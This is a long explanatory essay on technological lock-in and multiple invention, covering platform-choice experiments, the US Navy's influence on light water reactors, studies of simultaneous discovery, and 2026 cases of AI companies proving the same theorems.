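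Heggedal and Helland, with 108 students in Norway, got the same result from the original payoffs. They then changed one payoff, so that a player who was the only one of their type on B, with both players of the other type there, earned 19 points after the fee instead of 8. Coordination broke down. When B, the worse platform, had the head start, the better platform's share was below 30 per cent throughout the last ten rounds, compared with over 80 per cent under the original payoffs. In theory the change shouldn't matter, because it leaves everyone's best response to the others unchanged and no stable outcome includes that payoff.

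They also found that a head start for the worse platform lowered the probability that a player chose the better one, by 9 percentage points under the original payoffs and by 11 under the changed ones. But they didn't produce a QWERTY, in which a market settles on the worse technology and stays there. Under the changed payoffs the markets were confused, with 27 per cent of players switching platform from one round to the next in the final set of rounds, against 4 per cent under the original payoffs.

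A group of four can escape from a bad platform much more easily than a country can, because one member who moves may bring the others along. A typist in 1900 had no such chance of bringing along the nation's offices. In the game, a player on B with ten rounds left loses 6 points in the first round by moving to A alone. If the other three then follow, the player gains 2 points in each of the remaining nine rounds, or 18 in all. The gamble is worth taking if the chance that they follow is better than one in three, which is quite plausible when three people are looking at the same table of payoffs.

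Unlike the buyers in Arthur's model, the players could also change platforms every round without losing anything they had bought or learned. Hossain and Morgan therefore tested whether expectations alone can keep people on a worse product, and found that in small groups with clear payoffs they usually can't. Their experiment provides little evidence about lock-in that comes from skills or equipment. According to Marginal Revolution, the theory should probably be "laid to rest", except for languages, where switching is difficult. Touch typists face a somewhat similar difficulty when they change keyboard layouts.

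Early choices mattered more in other experiments. In *Product adoption and pricing with network externalities*, when early buyers had built a strong network around one technology, more than 80 per cent of later buyers joined it, even though it usually cost more. They weren't necessarily wrong, since a bigger network can be worth a higher price. In *Enforced compatibility and control of switching costs in markets with network externalities*, Kopczewski, Krawczyk and Kusztelak (2013) had students play both sellers and buyers. Making the products compatible or switching cheaper didn't affect the sellers' pricing, but it helped buyers move to whichever product was currently cheaper.

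### How much lock-in the cases support

None of the three products passes all three tests. This counts against the idea that markets often get stuck with inferior consumer goods, because David and Arthur chose examples that looked promising. If one of their best examples is a keyboard that is perhaps 5 per cent too slow, big and obvious mistakes of this kind are probably rare.

Early events still mattered, though being first to market did not matter much. Betamax was first and lost, and petrol cars won after trailing their rivals. It helped more to be ahead when people began to make hard-to-reverse investments in typing skills, film libraries and car factories. A lead of 5,000 typewriters was a large advantage just before touch typing spread, but would have been a very small one ten years after a competitor's layout had become standard in typing schools.

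The keyboard is also the easiest of these cases to judge, because a layout doesn't improve with use. Anyone can test Dvorak against QWERTY today on equal terms. Batteries and engines improve with development, and petrol engines got decades of work that electric cars mostly missed. Nobody can say how good an electric car of 1940 would have been if Ford and General Motors had spent thirty years on it. An early lead can do the most damage when technologies improve this way, though that damage is also the hardest to measure.

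## How did submarines influence which nuclear power stations were built?

Reactor designs improve as people build and run them. Most nuclear power stations today use light water reactors, which the US Navy first developed to power submarines. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) argues that the Navy's work gave light water a head start that other designs never made up, even though experts considered some of them better. If he is right, the Navy's need for a compact submarine engine largely determined how power stations on land would work and how they could fail.

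### Three kinds of reactor

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Slow neutrons do this best, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. They also need a coolant to carry away the heat, which makes steam for a turbine. Uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium.

Light water reactors use ordinary water as both moderator and coolant. Water slows neutrons in about a fifth of the distance that graphite needs, so the core can be small. But water also absorbs neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched uranium, which contains extra uranium-235. In a pressurised water reactor, high pressure stops the water from boiling, while in a boiling water reactor it turns to steam in the core.

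Heavy water reactors use water containing deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water makes up only about one part in 5,000 of natural water and is expensive to separate, but it absorbs so few neutrons that the reactor can run on natural uranium. Gas graphite reactors have a graphite moderator and a gas coolant, usually carbon dioxide. They can also run on natural uranium, but their cores are much bigger.

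In the 1950s nobody knew which reactor design would make the best power station. According to Cowan, about 100 types had not been ruled out in 1955, and engineers were still seriously considering about 12 in 1958. Cost estimates didn't help much. In 1954 Theodore Stern summarised studies that put electricity from a boiling water reactor at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, from a pressurised water reactor at 6.8 and from a sodium-cooled graphite reactor at 10.3. He warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error.

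### Why the Navy chose water

A diesel submarine needs air for its engines, so it can't travel fast underwater for long. A nuclear reactor removes that limit if it fits inside the hull and doesn't break down.

In 1946 the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, to the nuclear laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a small group of colleagues. Duncan (1990) writes in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* that he arrived knowing almost nothing about atomic energy and had no mandate, organisation or laboratory. He spent the next two years lobbying for all three. By 1949 he was running a programme for both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled American nuclear technology. Cowan instead puts him in charge of naval nuclear propulsion from 1946.

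The physicist Alvin Weinberg and his colleagues at Oak Ridge suggested pressurised water for submarine reactors. According to Touran (2020), in *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, they did so because a water reactor could be very compact and naval engineers already knew how to work with water. Atomic Insights' *Pressurized Water* adds that a small core needed less uranium, which people then thought was very scarce.

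Water wasn't the obvious choice of coolant, though. An early Navy report on nuclear submarines had proposed a liquid mixture of sodium and potassium metal (U.S. Naval Institute, 1970). Rickover told Congress in 1957 that ten years earlier "we thought sodium had a better chance of working than water" (quoted in Davis, 2016, *A Small But Nagging Point*). Cowan says that Rickover settled on water before studies of the alternatives were complete.

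The Navy gave sodium a real trial. It dropped gas cooling in 1949, according to the Naval Submarine League, but built both water and sodium reactors at full scale. The water-cooled *Nautilus* went to sea in January 1955 and was a success. The sodium-cooled *Seawolf* followed, but leaks in its steam system kept it below about 60 per cent of full power, and the Navy eventually replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one. Davis says the Navy never considered a sodium plant again. One submarine is a small sample, and in Cowan's bandit model a good technology can easily lose out after an unlucky first trial.

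The Navy's motive probably mattered more than Rickover's preference among coolants. Any navy would have wanted a small, dependable reactor, and the limited space in a submarine's hull counted against gas cooling whoever was in charge. Rickover had a clearer effect on timing. He skipped a cheaper pilot model, against the advice of Weinberg and others, and built a full-size prototype in Idaho at the same time as the submarine. The prototype reached full power in mid-1953, just as the government was choosing a design for its first large civilian power station.

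### From the submarine to the power station

The first Soviet atomic bomb test, in 1949, seems at first to have slowed the American civilian programme, although Cowan argues that it hurried it. According to Duncan, the test was one of several crises that led the United States to make more bombs, which used up almost all its uranium and left little for civilian reactors. American Heritage quotes Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1950 to 1953, describing the whole atomic effort as "largely a weapons program". In April 1950 General Electric's sodium-cooled reactor project, which was meant to lead to economic civilian power, became the submarine project that produced *Seawolf*. Touran attributes this partly to the worsening military situation and partly to technical difficulties.

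By the end of 1951 new American mines had eased the uranium shortage. Competition with the Soviet Union became a reason to build a civilian plant quickly, which favoured whichever design was ready.

In April 1953, to save money, President Eisenhower's administration cancelled a water reactor that Rickover was developing for an aircraft carrier. The Commission proposed turning it into a civilian power station. Cowan describes this as a fall-back for Rickover, who would have preferred to keep the carrier project. Much of the Commission's reactor staff opposed the power station because they thought the design wasted uranium-235 and was too small to produce electricity economically. They also feared that building it for prestige would distort the development of other reactors. Some wanted to spend a few months comparing designs first, including heavy-water ones.

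The commissioners gave the project to Rickover on 16 June 1953 and confirmed the decision on 9 July, after a new chairman forced a review. Duncan thinks Rickover got the project only because one commissioner, Thomas Murray, backed him so strongly. The decision was close, but a few more months of study might well have led to another light water reactor, perhaps a bigger one, because no other design had a full-size prototype that worked so well.

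The plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957 with a capacity of 60 megawatts. Touran puts its construction cost at about ten times that of an equivalent fossil fuel plant. It was not commercially viable, but it trained people and settled many technical details. In April 1955, for instance, tests showed that the uranium alloy planned for most of the fuel corroded in hot water. Rickover switched to uranium dioxide, which was still at an early stage of development, and the power industry later adopted it widely.

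Under Rickover, the engineering at Shippingport was exceptionally cautious. Duncan describes four barriers between the radioactive fuel and the outside world: a corrosion-resistant alloy around the fuel, a sealed cooling system, steel containers around the reactor and its steam system, and an underground site. If the submarine programme made nuclear power less safe, it did so by narrowing the choice of reactor rather than through careless engineering.

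### How light water got ahead

Light water reactors were behind at first in the market for power stations. Britain opened Calder Hall, a gas-cooled graphite plant, in 1956. According to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years. They too owed their start to the military, because operators could refuel them without shutting them down, which made them good at producing plutonium for bombs.

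Light-water reactors had a lead in experience and factories. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. The two main reactor builders, Westinghouse and General Electric, had also finished or started eight power reactors in America and Europe. In *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*, Di Nucci also attributes light water's early success to military research and close ties between industry and government.

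In 1963 General Electric announced that it would build a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, at a fixed price and bear any unexpected costs itself. The company promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 per cent less than the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965.

Buyers placed these orders with little operating evidence to support them. Cowan cites Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, who found that the average reactor ordered in 1968 had a capacity of 926 megawatts, while the largest light water reactor that had run for at least a year had a capacity of only 200. Buyers relied on the manufacturers' promises and on one another. Europeans saw American orders as proof that light water worked, and American utilities took it as confirmation when Europeans began to abandon their own gas graphite designs.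 The US government also subsidised exports, but only of reactor types tested in the United States.

Light water also gained an advantage from learning by doing, though perhaps a smaller one than the story suggests. Cowan cites a 1982 estimate by Martin Zimmerman that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 per cent, and completing a second cut it by a further 4 per cent. If the same was true of other designs, a rival could have gained most of the benefit by building two plants. But it would have had difficulty finding customers for those two while Westinghouse and General Electric were offering fixed prices and could point to a fleet of submarines.

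A later decision made it even harder for other designs to catch up. Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover's who had led the Shippingport team, took over the Commission's reactor development in 1964. According to Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, around 1968 he put all its resources into one design, a sodium-cooled breeder that would make more fuel than it used. The national laboratories had to stop work on gas-cooled and molten salt reactors, and to cut back and later end their research on light water safety. In 1967 the director of Argonne, one of these laboratories, had complained that the laboratory's purpose was "not to build submarines but to produce knowledge". Light water had already taken the lead before Shaw's decision, but the decision helps explain why no other design overtook it in America.

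### Was light water worse?

Cowan's main evidence on performance is the load factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Up to 1987, light water and gas graphite reactors both averaged 63 per cent, and heavy water reactors averaged 73 per cent. A heavy water plant therefore produced about 16 per cent more electricity than a light water plant of the same size, and could cost that much more to build without raising the construction cost per unit of electricity.

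These averages don't separate the effect of the reactor design from the effect of its operators. Cowan acknowledges that the averages also ignore differences in regulation. If each country counts equally, regardless of how many reactors it has, light water does much better, largely because of Belgium and Sweden, but heavy water still does best.

He also compares costs at Pickering, a heavy water station near Toronto, with those of an equivalent light water plant, and again heavy water does better. The size of the advantage depends on how well the hypothetical light water plant would have run. The higher estimate of its costs assumes the world average load factor, and the lower one assumes that Ontario Hydro, Pickering's owner, would have run it better than most. Ontario Hydro, which had an interest in the result, also supplied some of the figures.

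The safety argument is about loss of coolant. In a light water reactor this also removes the moderator, so the chain reaction stops, but the fuel goes on producing heat from radioactive decay. Cowan points out that the other types of core heat up more slowly. Suppose the fuel is giving off 30 megawatts, roughly what a large reactor's fuel produces a few hours after shutdown. A hundred tonnes of uranium dioxide needs about 30 megajoules to warm by one degree, so without cooling it would heat up by 1,000 degrees in about 17 minutes, enough to wreck the metal tubes that hold it. If the heat could also spread evenly through 1,000 tonnes of graphite, the same rise would take about 14 hours. Heat doesn't spread so evenly in real cores, but the compactness that suited a submarine leaves operators with less time to respond.

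Extra time would have helped in some accidents more than others. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators took more than two hours to close the valve that was leaking the reactor's water, and by then the core was overheating. A core that heated up over many hours might have survived. Fukushima's reactors had no outside power for more than a week in 2011, so a few extra hours would have made less difference. Graphite also does not make a reactor safe in every respect. Chernobyl had a graphite moderator, but its disaster began with a sudden surge in power, which a slow-heating core does little to prevent.

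Rofer argues that the safety research Shaw ended might have produced modifications in time to prevent both Three Mile Island and Fukushima. That is possible but hard to establish, since reactor owners would also have had to adopt the modifications. If she is right, much of the harm came from neglecting safety research on the design that won, and might have been avoided without choosing a different design.

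Cowan admits that nobody can show definitively that light water is inferior. He defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefits if it had been the one to survive, and no other design has had anything like light water's decades of development. Some later writers are less cautious. For example, Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) states that light water blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical".

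Later operating records make that claim harder to defend. American light water reactors have run at load factors of around 90 per cent for most of this century, far above the figures Cowan had. Ontario Hydro decided in 1997 to shut down seven of its older heavy water reactors after a review found serious failings in how it ran and maintained them. But this doesn't prove that light water was the better design all along, since engineers and operators also had the most practice with it.

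### Would light water have won anyway?

Britain and Canada pursued other designs, but they are only partial comparisons because they lacked the large uranium enrichment plants that the United States had built for its bombs. Natural uranium made sense for them, while enriched fuel was an easier choice for the Americans, with or without a submarine. Some of the Navy's apparent influence may therefore have come from the wartime bomb project.

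Britain's second generation of gas graphite stations used the advanced gas-cooled reactor. The early ones took far too long to build, though Cowan notes that from the mid-1980s they looked more reliable than other reactors. By then it was too late to win many customers, and Britain began building a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell in the late 1980s. Canada stayed with heavy water and exported some of its reactors. Its experience shows that a country could keep a different technology going for decades if its government and main utility were committed to it, even if most other countries did not adopt it.

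The Soviet Union provides some evidence that light water had merits of its own. Touran lists seven types of reactor in the Soviet plans for 1960, including large ones that would use water as both moderator and coolant. But the Soviet Union also had submarines to power, so its plans don't show what a country without a nuclear navy would have chosen. Most other countries that adopted light water did so after American companies had begun selling it, so their choices aren't independent evidence.

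Light-water reactors would probably have been one of the main types even without the submarine programme, because they were compact, used a familiar fluid, and were among the cheapest designs in 1954 estimates. But they would have entered the 1960s without a trained industry behind them, and several designs would probably have competed for longer. So there is good evidence that the Navy influenced which reactor got ahead, but not that it left the world with a worse one.

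In 2026 light water reactors still dominate. Heavy water reactors run mainly in Canada and India, and Britain's last gas-cooled reactors are close to retirement. China has commercially operated a small gas-cooled plant of a newer kind since December 2023. Russia generates electricity with sodium-cooled reactors, and the American company TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming with government support.

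Such newcomers face obstacles that their predecessors in the 1950s did not. Nuclear Engineering International points out that safety regulations developed alongside light water, so they fit other designs poorly, and suggests that new designs might do better starting in niches such as industrial heat. It also doubts that a crisis of confidence in light water would help them, because the public would be more likely to give up on nuclear power altogether. Their builders also cannot simply resume the work that Shaw stopped. Rofer writes that experiments from the 1960s are barely proof of concept today, because regulations and technology have changed too much for engineers to rely on the old data.

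## Would someone else have invented it anyway?

Light water reactors would probably have reached the market without the submarine programme, because other people had good reasons to build them. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, extend this reasoning to all technology in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They argue that every invention depends on earlier ones, and that once those exist, someone soon makes the new one. In their view, people discover the "tech tree" (a term from strategy games for a chart of which inventions unlock which others) but cannot choose its shape.

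People who think someone else would have invented a technology anyway draw half of their evidence from simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and running a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both submitted papers to the US patent office describing almost identical telephones. Bell's application was the fifth entry that day, and Gray's filing was the thirty-ninth.

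The other half of the evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, money, the concept of zero, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

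Hall and Héroult could read the same chemistry, so their independent invention of the same process suggests that cheap aluminium would have arrived only slightly later without either man. It doesn't show that chemistry had to develop as it did. The Aztecs and the Spanish shared no science, so comparing their technologies is a better test of whether the order and form of technologies are fixed.

### Carts, concrete and hourglasses

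In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, accepts that inventions have prerequisites and that several people often spot the same opportunity. But he thinks the Aztecs show that a society can have the prerequisites for an invention and still not develop it. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never built carts, wagons or potter's wheels, although the Maya had raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to the lack of draught animals. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs instead of using them to pull carts.

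Mesoamerican wheeled toys support the point made by Mechanize's founders that people on both sides of the Atlantic thought of the wheel, but only the Old World made much use of it. The order of invention also doesn't fit their claim that humanity develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. Carts came thousands of years before zero in the Old World, while Mesoamerica developed zero but never carts.

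Mechanize's founders could answer that the Aztecs would have built carts eventually. Drago calls this sort of answer unfalsifiable and adds that later Mexican carts don't support it, because a technology that spreads from elsewhere is not a second invention. The claim would be testable if it came with a deadline, but the Spanish conquest made it impossible to find out whether the Aztecs would have built carts on their own.

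Drago gives other examples. Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. These cases show that people can lose a technology for many centuries, which counts against the view that inventions appear as soon as conditions allow.

The hourglass also seems to have arrived long after it became possible. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who has put more than 1,550 technologies on a timeline, points out in Asterisk that hourglasses need blown glass, which people in the Middle East could make about 2,000 years ago. The earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Water clocks already told the time, so perhaps nobody badly wanted an hourglass. By contrast, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train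 GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Each side can keep citing examples that suit it, so settling the question requires counting short and long lags across many technologies.

### Counting parallel inventions

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of multiple discoveries, 148 of them according to the magazine Heleo. By 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, had 261. He concluded that multiple discovery is the dominant pattern in science and that discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones "requiring special explanation".

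A list like this doesn't show how many discoveries were made in total. Merton was right if his 261 cases came out of 500 discoveries, but if they came out of 50,000, only about one discovery in 200 was a multiple.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, took the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for parallel work on each, to measure how often multiple invention occurs. He counted failed attempts that were on the right lines and earlier descriptions that included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. He tried to leave out copies, such as the vulcanised rubber that Thomas Hancock developed in England after getting hold of a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

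Potter found some parallel effort for 105 of the 190 inventions (55 per cent). For 72 of the 190 (38 per cent), somebody else succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The overall rate of parallel effort was about the same for electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions, and it didn't clearly change over the period.

That is a lot of duplication, but less than some writers suggest. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley says surveys show that "almost all" significant new technologies had two or more independent inventors at nearly the same time.

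Potter's figures may overstate or understate how long an invention would have been delayed without its inventor. He found no second success for 118 inventions, but a working machine gives others a good reason to stop trying, so some of those inventors may have been only a year or two ahead. Nor does a parallel effort guarantee that the delay would have been short. Potter counts Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 transistor patent as a parallel effort, although Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built the device with the materials of the time, and Bell Labs didn't file its own patent until 1948. Even Gray's telephone was hard for Potter to classify, because it could count as either a serious attempt or just an earlier description.

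Two inventors who solve the same problem may build different machines. Gustaf de Laval's steam turbine of 1882 worked differently from the one Charles Parsons built in 1884. Without Parsons, the world would still have had a steam turbine, but perhaps not the kind he designed.

### Ordinary papers and patents

Few inventions are important enough to appear on Wikipedia's timeline. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews studies of more ordinary work and finds much lower rates of independent discovery.

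In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Sixty-three per cent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

Painter and colleagues (2020) tracked technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine and that later papers picked up. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6 per cent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this overstates how often people introduced the same word independently, since one author may have written several of the papers, and suggests 2 to 3 per cent instead.

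Independent discoveries can be counted more accurately in research on protein structures. Biologists who work out a protein's three-dimensional shape have to deposit it in a shared database before they publish, and the database keeps it secret until publication. The record therefore includes teams that finished the same job without knowing about each other, even if the slower team never published. An early version of the main study found independent discovery for 2.9 per cent of proteins. The final version, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), identified 1,611 races among 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017. About 5 per cent of projects were in a race. A team that had finished its work had about a 3 per cent chance of losing one, whereas structural biologists guessed 27 per cent.

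The lowest figure for parallel invention comes from patents. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two applications covered the same invention, the patent office decided between them in a hearing called an interference. It issued 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014, equal to 0.02 per cent of the about 6.3 million applications made over a comparable period. This figure must be too low, because it misses everyone who saw a competitor's product and didn't bother to apply.

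Clancy also looked at whether later applicants reinvent what is already in the patent record. Examiners cited about 14 per cent of patents issued between 1999 and 2007 when rejecting a later application as not new. He estimates that at most 57 per cent of these rejections were fatal to the application, which gives a reinvention rate of up to 8 per cent over ten years. He gives this estimate little weight because some of those applicants had probably read the earlier patent and tried to adapt it, while many people who could have reinvented the invention will have searched the record first and given up.

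### From a yearly rate to a delay

These studies measure how often two people find the same thing at about the same time. To estimate counterfactual delay we need to know how long everyone else would have taken if the first person had dropped the idea. Clancy gets there with some simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance that somebody else publishes the idea in any given year. Then

chance that nobody has published it after n years = (1 − p)ⁿ.

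| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance that nobody finds it within 20 years | Years until rediscovery is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 |
| 0.8% | 85% | 86 |
| 2% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |

At 2 to 3 per cent a year, an abandoned idea would more likely than not still be missing two decades later. This result depends on several assumptions. Clancy assumes that a project takes a year, so that a 2 to 3 per cent chance of losing out over one project is also the yearly chance. If a project takes two years, the chance of a twenty-year gap rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. He also keeps p constant, though it might rise as people learn more about related topics, or fall as they lose interest in the subject.

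The protein data suggest that the assumption about time can also be wrong in the other direction. Hill and Stein count a team as beaten only if a rival's structure became public after the team deposited its own but before that deposit was released. This window usually lasts two to six months. A 3 per cent chance in four months is about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, rediscovery is more likely than not within eight years, and the chance of a twenty-year gap is 16 per cent. Hill and Stein's count also leaves out teams that lost before depositing anything.

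Proteins are probably a favourable case, since everybody can see the targets and each has one right answer. But the twenty-year figure depends heavily on how much work the 3 per cent covers. The implied delay is decades if it covers a year's work, but less than one decade if it covers a few months.

### Why the counts disagree

Potter's 38 to 55 per cent and Clancy's 2 to 3 per cent can both be right, because Potter looked only at inventions that turned out to be historic, and important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that more than one team solved got 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

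An average rate of rediscovery can hide large differences between ideas. Suppose that 95 of every 100 ideas have a 1 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year and the other five have a 30 per cent chance. The average is just under 2.5 per cent, in the middle of Clancy's range. Yet an idea in the larger group has an 82 per cent chance of going twenty years without being rediscovered, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for one in the smaller group. Clancy concludes that foundational ideas are likely to be found by someone else if their original discoverers miss them, but that the more specialised ideas that build on them may not be.

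Some of the gap also comes from how people count duplicates. Potter accepts forerunners from decades earlier, whereas the studies of papers and proteins look for duplicates within a year or a few months. Historians have spent far more time looking for rivals to famous inventors like Edison than to obscure ones, and Potter admits that he couldn't easily repeat his exercise for minor inventions, because hardly anybody writes about them.

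Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered. Few people look for them, so there may be no one to take over if the discoverer gives up. Consistent with this, Lemley observes that inventions with a single inventor often began with an accident or a mistake in an experiment. Potter is less worried, because his list includes discoveries such as electrical induction, whose value people recognised only later, and still shows a high rate of duplication. He calls this weak evidence, since he didn't calculate a separate rate for these discoveries.

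### Scientists cut off from one another

If science unfolds in a fixed order, two groups of scientists who lose contact should keep making the same discoveries. The First World War broke contact between scientists in the Allied countries and those in the Central Powers. According to Clancy's account of a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent.

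The study then compared the titles of scientific papers, translated into English and reduced to word stems. For each paper, the researchers found the five most similar titles from its own country, from allied countries and from the enemy side. Before 1914, the closest enemy titles were about as similar as the closest domestic ones. The enemy titles became less similar in each year of the war, and the two sides' titles didn't fully converge afterwards.

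Titles show what scientists were working on, and the two sides may have had different wartime needs, so isolation may not explain all of the divergence. Four years is also too short to tell whether each side would eventually have made the other's discoveries. Another of their results is more informative. Scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad published fewer papers in top journals after 1914, compared with those who had relied on leading research at home. Evidently their own countrymen didn't quickly replace the foreign research they could no longer get.

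The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012) describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability theory in Moscow from the 1930s and attracted students such as Vladimir Arnold, who opened a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size of their profession would predict. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told *The New York Times* about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. He had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it, and then found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

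This is what Clancy's arithmetic predicts, though the effect may have been smaller. At 2 or 3 per cent a year, most Soviet discoveries should have been missing from American mathematics after twenty years of complete isolation. American citations of Soviet papers did rise sharply when the isolation ended, yet the total number of papers and the citations they received hardly changed. The most important ideas may have crossed the iron curtain anyway, or Americans may have found them independently. To find out, Clancy suggests taking the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never circulated abroad and checking how many had an American equivalent.

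### When scientists die or emigrate

A scientist's death removes one person but leaves the published knowledge in place, so it is a more direct test of whether individuals are replaceable. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compared each scientist's specialities with similar ones whose leading figure was still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published around 8 per cent more. The newcomers' papers built on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

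So other people did fill the space, but with different research. How quickly they arrived fits a determinist view. Their choice of research is harder to reconcile with that view, because if the field had only one path ahead, the newcomers should have carried on where the star left off.

The opposite experiment is to add people. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists from German universities, and some chemists moved to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared American patenting in the émigrés' fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. The increase might have occurred because the émigrés specialised in fields that were about to grow in America anyway, or because chemists in growing fields were more likely to find jobs there. The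 researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the fields of all the dismissed chemists, wherever they ended up, and still found a substantial increase.

Most of the gain came from Americans who were new to these fields, not from existing inventors becoming more productive. If those Americans had been about to enter anyway, a few arrivals from Germany would have made little difference. We can't tell from patent counts whether Americans would have made the same inventions ten years later, or whether German firms would have made them first.

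New arrivals don't always have this effect. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to America, and Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive. A likely reason for the difference is that universities had a limited number of jobs for mathematicians, while the chemical industry of the 1930s and 1940s could hire more chemists.

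### Two AI companies, the same theorems

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to make the same discoveries only hours apart. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later (Zhang, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). Both companies' models proved that calculating the permanent, a number derived from an n-by-n grid of numbers, takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of n.

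A four-hour gap between the two papers would once have been enough to prove they were independent, but it no longer is. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks their techniques look similar, since both compress the problem and then use diagonalisation, an old method for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. He had reported in October that an internal OpenAI model needed about three hours of heavy computing, on average, for each of the hundreds of open problems it had just solved. A company could therefore, in principle, read a rival's proof in the morning and have its own version by the evening.

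The content of the papers is better evidence. Anthropic's model showed that the number of operations grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is a constant. OpenAI's result is weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Somebody working from Anthropic's paper would have had little reason to stop at a weaker result, and Zhang reports that the proofs differ in some key steps. The two results were probably independent. If so, without Anthropic, the weaker result would still have arrived about four hours later.

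A month earlier, both companies had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Samoilova (2026) states in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that they did so independently, but doesn't explain how anybody knows this. Even if neither company saw the other's proof, either might have heard what the other was working on.

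A rumour that someone has solved a problem can be enough to affect when others solve it. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had said that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved several closely related problems. They had used a variety of AI models, including OpenAI's, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI had started work on 1 September because its researchers had heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company then put roughly 10,000 AI agents to work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American (2026) that the company had not used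 the pair's prompts or proofs. Even if OpenAI's proof didn't draw on their work, the rumours probably influenced when OpenAI started, so we can't infer from the short gap between the announcements how long it would have taken on its own.

Like the old lists of multiples, these cases don't show what share of all discoveries were duplicated. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems before its October release and solved 372 of them. We can't infer from a few famous duplicates how many of the others Anthropic would have solved too. Both companies had strong reasons to attempt the best-known problems in mathematics, so these theorems are among the discoveries most likely to have been made by someone else anyway.

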